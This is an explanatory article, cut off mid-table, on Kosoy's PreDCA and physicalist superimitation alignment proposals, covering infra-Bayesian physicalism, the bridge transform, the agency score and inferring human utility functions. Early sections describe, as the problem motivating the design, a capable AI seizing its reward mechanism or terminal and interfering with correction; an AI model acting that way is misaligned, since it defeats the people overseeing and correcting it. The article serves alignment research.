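# Precursor detection and physicalist superimitation: proposals for an AI that finds its user in the world and acts on that user's values

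## The problem, the three versions of the proposal, and the physicalist theory beneath them

Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) is a design for an artificial intelligence that finds its user in the world, infers what that person values and acts on those values. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, proposed it in 2022. The design exists only on paper, and in her 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes its successor as a hypothesized protocol.

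### A target nobody can write down

Suppose somebody switches on a very capable machine and wants it to act on their values. They cannot give it a formula for those values or for themselves, and simple substitutes soon fail. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay on why alignment is technically difficult, considers the rule that the machine should obey whoever has access to a certain terminal. A machine following that rule could seize the terminal and then obey only itself. Defining the user as a perfectly rational pursuer of some goal doesn't work either, because no human being fits that description.

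Engineers usually get around this with reinforcement learning. They send the machine a reward, a number that rises when it does well, and train it to make the number large. The reward stands in for the values. But a physical mechanism has to deliver the reward, and a sufficiently capable machine could take over that mechanism and give itself the maximum reward from then on, regardless of what happens to the people it was supposed to serve. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that the incentive to do this lasts as long as rewarding behaviour is the designers' only tool.

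The essay accepts that machines can learn to recognise cats without anyone writing a formula for a cat, but it argues that learning what people want is riskier. A photograph either shows a cat or it doesn't, whereas people want very different things in different circumstances, and a machine has to explore and act to find out what they want. It may therefore become competent before it has learned to care about the person, and it could then interfere with attempts to correct it. This is an argument about incentives, not a proof, and the essay allows that some limited learners, pessimistic about actions they have never tried, might be safe.

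Kosoy instead tries to write the target down. Her designs define the user as the agent that has a certain mathematical relation to the AI, and the AI is to act on that agent's values. The AI infers who the user is and what they value. This requires definitions of words like "agent", "value" and even "exists" that a program could apply to a description of the physical world, which is why so much of the proposal is theory.

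In late 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe the whole world and all computations, with no privileged place for the agent. PreDCA, a proposal that followed in 2022, uses IBP to find the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, pick out the user among them and assist that user. In 2023 Kosoy renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation (PSI). In this version, the AI acts as an enhanced form of its user would. By 2026 the current line of work was called computational superimitation (COSI).

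Very few people work on any of this. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Her undated funding request in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists a team of two, herself and Appel, and includes PSI as one candidate protocol within a much wider programme. About a year after IBP appeared, Kosoy judged PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment. She added that she had found no new problems with IBP but had made little progress on its open ones.

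### Preparing for the worst member of a set

IBP builds on an earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function gives each outcome a number. The guarantees for such an agent hold when one of its hypotheses matches the true world. An agent that is part of the world cannot meet this condition, because it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself. Two agents that model each other have the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends.

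An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It finds the lowest expected utility each action has under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this value is highest.

Suppose an AI must choose between two actions before learning whether a bit is 0 or 1. Action A yields 10 if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while action B yields 4 either way. The AI knows only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8, and has no grounds for preferring any value in that range. This is Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty to which no probability is assigned. The expected value of A is therefore between 2 and 8, while that of B is 4. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses B because its worst case is 4, compared with 2 for A. An agent that averaged over the range would use a probability of 0.5, value A at 5 and choose A.

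Neither action is better in every case. If the true probability is 0.3, A brings 3 on average and B is better. If it is 0.7, A brings 7 on average, which is 3 more than the AI gets by cautiously choosing B. But by choosing B, the AI can expect at least 4 wherever in the range the true probability lies.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview of April 2022, Filan asked why an agent shouldn't just average and accept the occasional bad bet. Kosoy answered with an example about an endless sequence of bits. Some regular law governs the bits in even positions, and the agent has no idea what governs the odd ones. A Bayesian agent treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. If two thirds of them are in fact zeros, none of its hypotheses is correct, and the mismatch on the odd bits can keep it from ever settling on the right law for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian agent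 can hold a hypothesis that specifies the even bits and leaves the odd bits unspecified.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and weigh the hypotheses with ordinary probabilities. It assumes the worst only within each set. The idea of choosing by the worst member of a set comes from imprecise probability theory, which economists and decision theorists developed. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule for updating such beliefs. She and Appel added, among other things, the connection with reinforcement learning.

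### Predicting one's inputs or describing the world

The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, favours simpler ones, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. All of its hypotheses are about what it will observe if it takes certain actions. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian because the model sharply separates the agent from everything else.

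An agent of this kind cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because they describe fields and particles, while the agent needs to predict the pixels of its camera. The hypothesis also needs bridge rules that translate between the two. These rules are messy, and Kosoy and Appel expect them to take more bits to state than the laws of physics do. This undercuts the reason for favouring simple hypotheses, which was that the world seems to follow simple laws.

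A Cartesian agent also forms strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description in the language of the agent's inputs, so the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all pixels go black, and then a constant of nature changes, is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. The agent has to take this hypothesis seriously. A physicist would reject it because that camera and that towel have no special place in the universe. The Cartesian agent also has no use for evolution or cosmology as explanations of its own existence, since its hypotheses begin with its first observation.

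One could object that this matters little in practice, because a bridge rule is a fixed amount of information, perhaps a few thousand bits, and an agent like AIXI would learn it after a modest number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the effort of learning can grow much faster than the length of what is learned. For example, an agent that can only guess and start again needs up to about a million attempts to find a 20-bit password. This reply makes the worry reasonable but doesn't settle it. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged when they published IBP that they had not proved their alternative learns any faster.

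The more serious defect for alignment concerns values. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, but people care about things they never see. A person may want fewer people to suffer from malaria, including people they will never hear of. An obvious patch is to have the agent estimate the unseen quantity from its observations and maximise the estimate. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that this estimate averages over many possible universes, so a guarantee about it may not hold in the universe the agent is actually in. Different agents also have different observations. If each agent's values are a function of its own observations, an alignment proposal has no common basis for saying that an AI's values agree with its user's, as it needs to do.

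A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, in whatever terms make the description simple. The agent then finds itself in that universe by looking for places where its own source code is running. This requires a definition of "running" that applies to a purely physical description.

### Programs, physical states and hypotheses

IBP needs three objects, which Kosoy and Appel write as Γ, Φ and Θ.

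Γ (gamma) is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has four members: both return 0, only the second returns 1, only the first returns 1, or both return 1. One of these assignments is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which, just as a person does not know the millionth digit of pi before working it out. Kosoy told Filan that Γ can harmlessly assign outputs even to programs that never finish and so return nothing, because no evidence about those outputs will ever turn up.

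Φ (phi) is the set of possible physical states, or possible histories, of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so the agent can consider one hypothesis that describes the world in terms of tables and cameras and another that describes it in terms of atoms.

Θ (theta) is the hypothesis itself, a joint belief about Γ and Φ that must include how the two depend on each other. For example, if a laptop is about to print a program's output, the agent may not know which number will appear, but it does know that the number on the screen will match the program's output. As in the rest of infra-Bayesianism, Θ is a set of distributions rather than a single one. Kosoy and Appel also allow measures that add up to less than 1, and whenever Θ contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one, down to the measure that is zero everywhere.

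This makes it easy to ask what would happen if a program returned 1. The agent keeps only the members of Θ that give no weight to any other output, and looks at what the physical world is like under them. This works only if Θ leaves the output open. If Θ already fixes the output at 0, only the zero measure remains, which gives no weight to any physical world.

Kosoy and Appel intend the agent to weigh its hypotheses using a prior that favours simple ones. Their article does not define this prior, though Kosoy told Filan that doing so would not be hard.

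### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ and determines which computations the world runs if Θ is true. For example, suppose a universe contains one robot, which makes one turn, so Φ has two members, left and right. There are two programs, P and Q. The hypothesis assigns no probabilities to their outputs, but it specifies that the robot turns left if P returns 0 and right if P returns 1.

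| P returns | Q returns | The robot turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left |
| 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 1 | right |

A program counts as running when a change in its output would change the physical world. Changing P's output from 0 to 1 changes a left turn to a right turn, so this universe runs P. The hypothesis doesn't require Q to run, because changing Q's output has no effect. The test doesn't refer to chips, memory or wires, so a robot made of gears would also pass it if its turn depended on P's output.

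In Kosoy and Appel's notation, the result is a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is the true assignment of outputs, x is the physical state, and α is the set of assignments, including y, that the physical facts leave open. Suppose both programs return 0 and the robot turns left. Someone who saw the turn could conclude that P returned 0 but nothing about Q. So α contains two assignments, one where both programs return 0 and one where only Q returns 1. The smaller α is, the more the physical facts determine about computations.

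The formal definition specifies which beliefs about triples the agent admits. Let s be any rule that replaces each assignment y with some assignment s(y). Given a candidate measure over triples, one applies s, deletes every triple in which s(y) falls outside α, and then forgets α. The candidate belongs to the bridge transform if the remainder belongs to Θ for every possible s. In other words, the physical state must remain possible however one changes the outputs of programs within α.

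In the robot example, one candidate puts all its weight on the triple in which both programs return 0, the robot turns left, and α contains all four assignments. This α would mean that the world determines nothing about either program's output. A rule that changes P's output to 1 gives an assignment that is still in α, so the triple stays, and the result is a world where P returns 1 and the robot turns left. Θ rules that out, so the candidate fails. A second candidate is the same, except that α contains only the two assignments in which P returns 0. The same rule now gives an assignment outside α, so the triple is removed, leaving the zero measure, which Θ always contains. A rule that changes only Q's output gives a left turn with P at 0 and Q at 1, which Θ allows, so this candidate passes.

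But so does a candidate with an even smaller α that contains only the true assignment and so implies that Q also runs. The bridge transform can show that a program must be running but never that one isn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the robot might reveal a scratch on its casing whose shape depends on Q, and if the definition had already excluded Q, that exclusion would have to be withdrawn. This limitation leads to the monotonicity requirement, an awkward restriction on what a physicalist agent can value.

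Real mechanisms are noisy, and the definition gives intermediate answers for them. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.9 when P returns 0 and 0.4 when P returns 1. The two patterns of behaviour share a probability of 0.4 for left and 0.1 for right, so their overlap is 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the largest probability with which P might not be running. The overlap is zero for the first robot, so P certainly runs, and it would be 1 for a robot that ignored P.

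The world can also determine how two programs' outputs are related without determining either output. Suppose the robot turns left when P and Q return the same thing and right when they differ. A left turn then shows that the outputs agree, so α contains "both 0" and "both 1". A yes-or-no answer about whether P runs in this universe can't express this relation, so the theory uses sets of assignments instead of a list of running programs.

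All this requires Knightian uncertainty. If the agent in the first robot example instead treats the output of Q as a fair coin flip, the candidate in which Q does not run, so that α leaves its output open, fails. Under the rule that changes every output of Q to 0, "Q returns 0" gets a total probability of 1, but the hypothesis gives it only one half. Q therefore counts as running although it affects nothing. Certainty also causes a problem, because an agent that is sure what 2 + 2 equals has no alternative output to compare, and the universe counts as running that sum everywhere. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that under ordinary Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program is always running, which makes the notion useless for finding anyone.

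For a related reason, the agent must transform each hypothesis separately before combining them. Suppose that when P returns 0, the robot turns left under one hypothesis and right under another. P runs under both. If the agent first blended the two hypotheses equally into a single belief about which way the robot turns, either turn could go with either output, and the turn would no longer carry information about P.

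Kosoy and Appel say that the intuition about changing outputs did not lead them to the definition, and that most of its justification lies in the properties they could prove. For example, discarding α from the transformed belief gives back the original Θ, and moving to a more detailed description of the same world never makes a computation disappear. They proved these properties for finite sets of programs and states. The theorems show that the definition is well behaved, but they cannot show that it captures what people mean when they say that a brain or a computer is running a program. Capturing that meaning matters more for a design that is supposed to use the definition to find a human being.

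### Finding oneself, and what there is to value

A physicalist agent looks for its own program first. This program takes the history of what the agent has seen and done and returns the next action. If the universe runs the program on a particular history, the agent exists in that universe and has lived through that history.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI working out whether, under some hypothesis, it will see a red room. The AI first supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, then supposes that it would raise its right hand instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the AI's program with a red room as input, so the AI will see one under that hypothesis. If the world is the same in both cases, the hypothesis doesn't put the AI in a red room. This is the same test used to find P in the robot, and it replaces the Cartesian agent's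 bridge rules.

In this theory, a program either runs on a given input or it doesn't, so the number of copies has no meaning. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms look like two copies of it. If the servers are moved side by side, and then replaced with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, it is hard to say when two copies became one. An AI can still find itself in two places in another sense, if the universe runs it on both a red room and a green room as inputs.

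The theory also limits which runs of its program an agent must treat as its own choices. Somebody could run the AI's program on a made-up history, with false memories. If the agent had to treat its choice in that run as its own, it could never trust its memory and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore count a history as real only if the universe also ran the program at every earlier step of that history. They call this part tentative because they had only one result supporting it.

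Such an agent cannot attach value to members of Φ, since every hypothesis has a different Φ. If it valued paperclips, for example, it could not evaluate a hypothesis about quantum fields that has no paperclips in its Φ. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations. How good a world is depends on the outputs of programs (y in the bridge transform) and on which facts about those outputs the physical world settles (α). For an agent that cares only about its own experience, the computations that matter are runs of its own program. For one that wants diamonds, they are simulations of the physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Human values, on their view, should not be very different, since most of what people care about involves other people, and each of us has something like a theory of people in which to define it.

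This gives an AI and its user common ground that Cartesian agents lack, because both can have values over the same computations however different their senses are. It also commits the proposal to the philosophical position that whatever matters about the world matters because of the computations it runs. Someone who thinks that the physical stuff itself matters will not accept this position, and the bridge transform is not an argument for it.

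### What PreDCA takes from the theory

PreDCA uses two abilities that IBP is supposed to provide. Given a hypothesis about the universe, the AI can use the bridge transform to tell which programs are running. Given a program, it can tell whether that program is an agent and what its goals are, using an agency score that measures how hard it would be to do as well by chance. *PreDCA*, Tamsin Leake's summary of the protocol, says that IBP makes all of the protocol's steps possible, from defining what an agent is to narrowing down which agent is the user.

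Together, the two abilities are Kosoy's answer to the problem of an AI that seizes control of its own reward. Before anyone switches the AI on, the universe is already running certain programs. Some of these are agents, one of which is the human user, and the AI's target is that program's utility function. Taking over the terminal, or even taking the user apart, would not change the target, because nothing the AI does can change which programs were running before it was switched on. Kosoy also expects a program to be more informative than a record of someone's choices, because it determines what that person would do even in situations they have never faced, including those that a very capable AI is likely to bring about.

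## Measuring agency and reading off a utility function

PreDCA uses the agency score, which Kosoy writes as g, to distinguish agents from other programs and to work out what each agent is trying to achieve. For a given goal, g compares the program's policy with policies chosen at random. A policy assigns an action to every history of actions and observations the program might face.

### How hard it is to do as well by chance

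For a program G and a utility function U, Leake's 2022 summary of PreDCA gives this definition:

g(G|U) = −log Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

G* is the policy that the program G actually follows. π (pi) is a rival policy drawn at random from ξ (xi), a probability distribution over policies. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if G followed π instead of G*.

The symbol ⌈G⌉ tells the utility function which agent it is dealing with. Leake describes it as a boundary around the agent, across which its inputs and outputs pass, while in IBP it is the agent's source code. The formula needs it because some goals refer to whoever holds them. Alice wants Alice to be happy and Bob wants Bob to be happy, and both can have the utility function "my own happiness", which comes out differently for each of them. Where this makes no difference, the formula shortens to

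g(G|U) = −log Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

With base-2 logarithms, g is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of policies that do at least as well as G*. Suppose ξ gives equal probability to 2^20 policies. If half of them do at least as well as G*, g is 1. If 1,024 of them do, g is 10. A policy that beats all the others gets 20, which is the maximum here because a policy always does as well as itself. The worst policy gets 0. The score also depends on the goal, so a strong chess program has a high g for winning at chess and a g close to 0 for losing.

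Leake's summary describes the probability as the chance that a random policy does worse than G*, but the formula uses the chance that it does at least as well. For the best of the 2^20 policies, the formula gives 20 bits. The chance that a random policy does worse is almost exactly 1, and minus the logarithm of that chance is only about a millionth of a bit.

The formula matches the one in Kosoy and Appel's IBP article, apart from a change of sign. Theirs uses a loss function, where lower is better, so the inequality is reversed. Their version also names ζ (zeta), the prior over hypotheses about the universe used to work out how well each policy would do. The score therefore depends on beliefs as well as goals. If someone carries an umbrella through a dry day because they expected rain, using a prior that was certain of dry weather may make a fondness for umbrellas look like a better explanation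 than a wish to stay dry. Kosoy's earlier measure for Cartesian agents let the prior vary along with the utility function, with a penalty for departing from a standard simplicity prior. The IBP article holds both the prior and the loss function fixed. PreDCA needs a physicalist version with an open loss function, which Kosoy has since said would be completely straightforward to write.

Kosoy noted that for a fixed goal and prior, her earlier measure is essentially what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already defined as optimization power. An agent's optimization power is greater when a smaller share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it brought about. Kosoy counts policies instead of outcomes.

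### From a score to a utility function

A high g alone is no evidence of a program's goal, because any program is optimal for a utility function U that equals 1 if the program behaves exactly as it does and 0 otherwise. Leake gives the example of a table, which is really good at being the exact table it is. Kosoy had met the same problem earlier, when she tried calling a policy goal-directed if it was optimal for some utility function and some beliefs. Every policy passes that test, since the utility function can reward only that policy, or the beliefs can include a catastrophe after any other behaviour.

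PreDCA therefore charges each utility function for its complexity. K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, is the length in bits of the shortest description of U that a computer could use. The rule for inferring a utility function is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)] = 2^(g(G|U) − K(U))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for every candidate U and scales the results to add up to 1. Each extra bit of description halves a utility function's probability, and each extra bit of g doubles it. Adding detail to a goal therefore raises its probability only if each added bit more than halves the share of policies that do as well.

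The difference g − K(U) also ranks programs by how agent-like they are. If the difference is large for some U, a briefly stated goal explains behaviour that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. For the table, the goal takes as long to state as the behaviour it should explain, so the difference stays around zero.

Martín Soto illustrates the rule with a basket of vegetables in a less mathematical account of PreDCA. Alice takes out an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits what she did perfectly, but "pick red things" also fits and is much simpler.

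As a numerical example, suppose Alice has four crates of 32 items each instead of the basket, and takes one item from each crate. There are 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 = 2^20 possible sequences of items, and each is an equally probable policy. The crates contain 4, 2, 2 and 2 red items, so 32 of the sequences, or one in 2^15, contain only red items. Assume that "pick red things" takes 10 bits to state. Naming a single sequence takes 20 bits, plus perhaps 3 more to say that Alice wants exactly that one. The other two description lengths below are also made up.

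| Utility function | Sequences that do as well | g | K(U) | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 32 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Pick red things, and a strawberry from the third crate | 16 | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| Anything will do | 2^20 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Pick exactly this sequence | 1 | 20 | 23 | −3 |

The rule makes "pick red things" 2^8, or 256, times as probable as "pick exactly this sequence". The strawberry clause adds one bit to g by halving the number of sequences that score as well, but it takes seven bits to state.

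Margins this small depend on the language of the descriptions. In a language with a single short word for Alice's exact sequence, the ranking would be reversed. More evidence makes the choice of language matter less. If Alice continues through 40 crates with the same proportions of red items, "pick red things" still takes 10 bits, but its g rises to 150 and its score to 140. The exact sequence now has a g of 200 but takes a little over 200 bits to state, so its score is still below zero. Kosoy makes the same point about her earlier measure, which changes only by a fixed amount when the language changes. She contrasts it with the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest. For some choices of language, AIXI may repeat one action forever to avoid the risk that any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

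The inference rule has the form of Bayes' theorem, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of a goal, but the other factor is not an ordinary likelihood. It is computed as if the agent had picked at random among all policies at least as good as the one it ended up with, so the threshold depends on the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. A proper likelihood sums to 1 over all the policies the agent might have followed. With 2^20 equally likely policies, this factor sums to about 2 for a goal that only separates success from failure, and to about 14 for a goal that ranks all policies without ties. Finely graded goals therefore get a bonus of nearly 3 bits over success-or-failure goals that does not come from evidence. The bonus is small compared with a score of 140, but it would matter in the four-crate example.

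An AI also could not apply the rule exactly, because no program can compute K(U) for every U. Leake explains that the AI would be given the formulas as definitions, just as they are written. It would then make increasingly good guesses about what they imply, perhaps with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

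### The goal of being exactly this brain

The exact sequence did badly with 40 crates because its description grew with the list. But Alice's choices come from her brain, and a description of that brain would generate her choices for any number of crates. The goal "act exactly as this brain would" therefore has a fixed length, and its g rises by 5 bits with each crate, compared with 3.75 bits for "pick red things". If the brain took a million bits to describe, copying it would become the more probable goal after about 800,000 crates.

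A commenter raised this objection under Leake's summary, after asking which prior over policies the formula uses. If ξ is uniform over all sequences of actions, and the number of actions is greater than the number of bits needed to specify the commenter's brain, the rule would seem to assign the commenter a utility function that is 1 for acting exactly like that brain and 0 for anything else. The commenter was not sure that this was plausible. If it did happen, the AI would treat every mistake the person had ever made as something they wanted.

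A policy specifies an action for every history an agent might face, including those that never happen, so it can contain that many actions even if nobody lives long enough to take them. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations has about 4 × 10^17 possible histories over 30 rounds. Under a uniform prior over policies, a utility function that requires an exact match on every history has a g of one bit per history. Each further round multiplies the number of histories by about four, so g soon exceeds the length of any description of a brain. With a uniform ξ, the objection is therefore even stronger than the commenter made it.

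Kosoy and Appel's definition works with any distribution ξ over policies, but they suggest a simplicity prior rather than a uniform one. Under this prior, a policy π has a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), so a random draw produces G* itself with a probability of about 2^(−K(G*)). This means g cannot exceed K(G*) by more than a constant, whatever the goal and however long the agent acts. The goal of copying the brain has to contain a description of the brain's policy, so its K(U) is about as large as K(G*) and its score stays around zero.

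Kosoy had already given this answer to an earlier version of the objection, which concerned her Cartesian measure. A commenter pointed out that any deterministic policy has a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy prescribes. Writing such a function seems to require adding only a little to the policy. Kosoy replied that the function is about as complex as the policy itself, which gives a score of about zero. An intelligent policy, by contrast, is far more complex than the goal that accounts for it. Some policies have no such goal, and they count as unintelligent under the measure.

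This answers the objection as the commenter stated it, but the simplicity prior also lowers the other scores. "Take the first red item in each crate" is a short policy, of perhaps 20 bits, so a random draw from the prior produces it about once in 2^20 tries, however many crates there are. g for "pick red things" can therefore no longer be much above 20, and its score after 40 crates falls from 140 to about 10. This is reasonable, since a simple sorting machine could do what Alice did, but it means that even unfailing success at an easy task is hardly evidence of agency.

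Under this prior, subtracting K(U) also corrects for the length of the goal's description. Suppose we give a general-purpose planner either a 10-bit goal or a 1,000-bit goal. Programs that do equally well at the longer goal are rarer by a factor of roughly 2^990, because they usually have to contain a description of it. The planner's g is therefore some 990 bits higher with the longer goal, even though the planner is no more capable. Subtracting K(U) removes this difference. Kosoy recommended a correction of this kind when comparing her measure with a related one.

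Even after subtracting K(U), the measure has to account for the length of a good planner, which can be very short if computing time is ignored. Kosoy noticed this when she first worked on the Cartesian measure. "The optimal policy for U" is a complete description of a policy, and it is only slightly longer than the descriptions of U and the prior that goes with it. Suppose a program for trying out every policy takes 500 bits, including its description of the prior. Then a program of length K(U) + 500 does at least as well as the agent, so the agent's score for U cannot be much above 500, however capable it is.

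She later corrected herself, because the problem can be avoided in principle. If the agent's beliefs come from the Solomonoff prior, the standard ideal form of the simplicity prior, no program can find the optimal policy exactly, so scores can be arbitrarily high even with no limit on computing. This probably doesn't help with people, though. A short program with an astronomically large but finite amount of computing could presumably come close enough to the optimum to outdo any person, so people would again get low scores.

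Kosoy's earlier measure avoids this by counting computation as well. It takes a weighted sum of a program's length, the memory it needs and the logarithm of the time it needs, counting preparation and running separately. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program. With a weight of one, trying 2^10,000 policies would add 10,000 bits, so the brute-force planner no longer has a low total. A policy then scores well if any program that does equally well has a high total.

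Kosoy's description of PreDCA includes computational resources among the measure's parameters, but the inference rule in Leake's summary penalizes utility functions only for their length. Combining the two would let the copying goal score well again. Suppose that ξ penalizes Alice's brain by a million bits for its length and 50 more for its running time. The goal of copying it would have a g of 1,000,050 but a K(U) of only about a million, so it would score about 50, well ahead of "pick red things". Kosoy's earlier measure avoids this too, because it penalizes goals for their computing at the same rates as policies, so a goal that includes running the brain receives the brain's full penalty. A version of the inference rule that accounts for computing would have to do the same.

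### Behaviour and the computations behind it

So far, we have judged a program's agency by its policy, as though agency were purely a matter of behaviour. Kosoy asks whether it is, because the question often comes up in discussions of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Her Cartesian measure seems purely behavioural, since it depends only on the policy. The physicalist version also depends on the source code, but she thinks this difference may be minor, because the code is used only to locate the agent in the universe.

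On closer examination, Kosoy concludes that the physicalist measure is far from purely behavioural, because a policy includes more than an onlooker would see. In IBP, an agent can use a computer, which she calls the envelope. Some of the agent's actions are commands to run a program on the envelope, and some of its observations are the results. Its policy therefore specifies which calculations it makes and what it does with each possible answer. She suggests that the policy in a sense reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

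Suppose two people give the same sum to the same charity. One first works out how many lives the money will save, and the other works out how much tax it will save. The second person would have kept the money if the tax calculation had come out differently. If these calculations count as part of each person's policy, the two policies differ, and different utility functions may fit them best.

This could be abused, because an interpreter could credit a system with any calculations that made its behaviour look clever. Kosoy therefore requires the calculations to be present in the physical world. IBP includes a relation, C, that specifies which histories are compatible with which assignments of outputs to programs. If an agent's history contains a command to multiply 37 by 43 and the answer 1,591, the history is compatible only with assignments in which that program returns 1,591. The agent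 exists with that history only if the history is compatible with every assignment in α, the set of assignments that the physical facts leave open. If α also contains an assignment in which the program returns 1,601, the physical facts do not determine the product, so the agent does not exist with that history.

The test would catch someone who only pretends to calculate, if nothing else in the universe does the same calculation. But if a calculator in the next room has multiplied the same two numbers, the physical facts determine the product, and the pretender passes. Kosoy acknowledged this weakness, and regards the condition as necessary but possibly too weak because it doesn't seem to establish a causal link between the physical presence of a calculation and what the agent observes.

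Specifying an agent therefore requires C as well as the source code. Kosoy thought that the definition of g might also need to penalize the complexity of C, which would make it harder to tailor C to a favoured interpretation. The power of the computer that C implies would be another measure of the agent's intelligence, besides g, and she said it might be useful to find natural ways to quantify that power.

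### Kosoy's confidence in the two formulas

Kosoy is more confident in the definition of g than in the inference rule, which she calls the utiliscope. In a reply to researchers planning a project on IBP and PreDCA, she said she was "pretty optimistic" that the definition of g is close to correct, though she saw room for quibbling over the details. She was also optimistic that some formula along the lines of the utiliscope is right, but she was far from confident in the specific one in her talk, which she called "just my best guess after thinking for a short time".

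This ordering fits the difficulties above, because the bonus for finely graded goals and the mismatch in penalties for computing both come from how the inference rule combines g with K(U). Either could be repaired without changing the definition of g. But PreDCA depends heavily on the inference rule, the weaker formula, because the AI would act on the utility functions it produces. Kosoy said she would be considerably more confident in the rule if someone proved non-trivial theorems showing that it does what one would intuitively want. She advised the group to begin with the Cartesian versions, which are likely to be simpler.

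## Whether human values fit the formula

PreDCA's inference rule will rank utility functions for any program, including one that describes a human. Whether an AI should act on the top-ranked function depends on three assumptions about people. The first is that a human is roughly an agent, so that some goal explains their behaviour better than chance does. The second is that a single utility function can represent what a human wants. The third is that a person's utility function is simpler than one that treats their mistakes as things they want, because the rule separates values from mistakes by preferring short descriptions. Soto relies on this third assumption in his account of PreDCA. He expects the preference for simplicity to pick out a user's values and leave out their shortcomings and biases, which he takes to be more complex.

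A smoker who wants to quit is a hard case for these proposals. Suppose Dana buys a packet of cigarettes every Thursday, smokes after dinner for the next few evenings, then on Sunday throws away the half-full packet and promises herself never to buy another.

### Whether a person has one utility function

Before Kosoy developed IBP, she debated this question on a research forum with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano doubted that any fixed ranking of states of affairs represented his behaviour well. A person might consist of several processes that want different things, or have preferences that change over time or depend on which options are open. They might also have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and the preferences they settle on might depend on the path their thinking takes. He expected real people to be messier than any of these models.

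Kosoy replied that a utility function only has to be a good standard for judging what a person does, not a description of everything they do. People who notice a bias in themselves usually conclude that they did something stupid, not that they don't know what they want. She also imagined an alien species with its own values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied cooperative aliens for generations, they would probably come to understand what the aliens wanted, much as physicists discover laws of nature. She argued that it should then be possible to specify this process mathematically and automate it. The argument makes it plausible that there is something to discover, but the researchers might well find that each alien wants several incompatible things.

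Christiano asked how Kosoy's procedure would handle a committee. She answered that if the members cooperate so well that no other joint policy could help one of them without hurting another, some weighted sum of their utility functions explains the committee's decisions. Christiano objected that almost no real committee is that efficient. Dana isn't either, if we picture her as a committee of two, an evening self who wants to smoke and a Sunday self who wants to quit. If she kept the half-full packet, she could smoke exactly as much for half the money, which both selves would prefer. So no weighted sum of their goals that puts a little weight on money explains what she does.

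Dana's preferences may also be vague. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, points out that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy, and considers it futile to "purify" such attitudes into exact preferences. Dana may have no exact answer to how many evening cigarettes are worth a year of life, but every utility function in PreDCA's ranking contains one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) allow for more than one function, describing AI assistance as helping a human to maximise "their utility function(s)", which the assistant must learn. An assistant with several functions could count one option as better for Dana only if all of them agreed. PreDCA's rule also yields many functions, but it gives each a probability, as if exactly one of them were hers and the AI didn't yet know which.

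### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Even if Dana has a single precise goal, her behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a goal and a planner. The goal is a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner turns the goal into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

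Any goal at all is compatible with any policy, because one can always suppose a planner that turns that goal into that policy. Five of the possible explanations of Dana are these:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Sensible, but gives in to cravings after dinner | Stay healthy |
| Always takes the best action | Do exactly what Dana does |
| Always takes the worst action | Avoid doing what Dana does |
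| Does what Dana does, whatever the goal | None |
| The planner in the top row, made to pursue the opposite of any goal it receives | Ruin her health |

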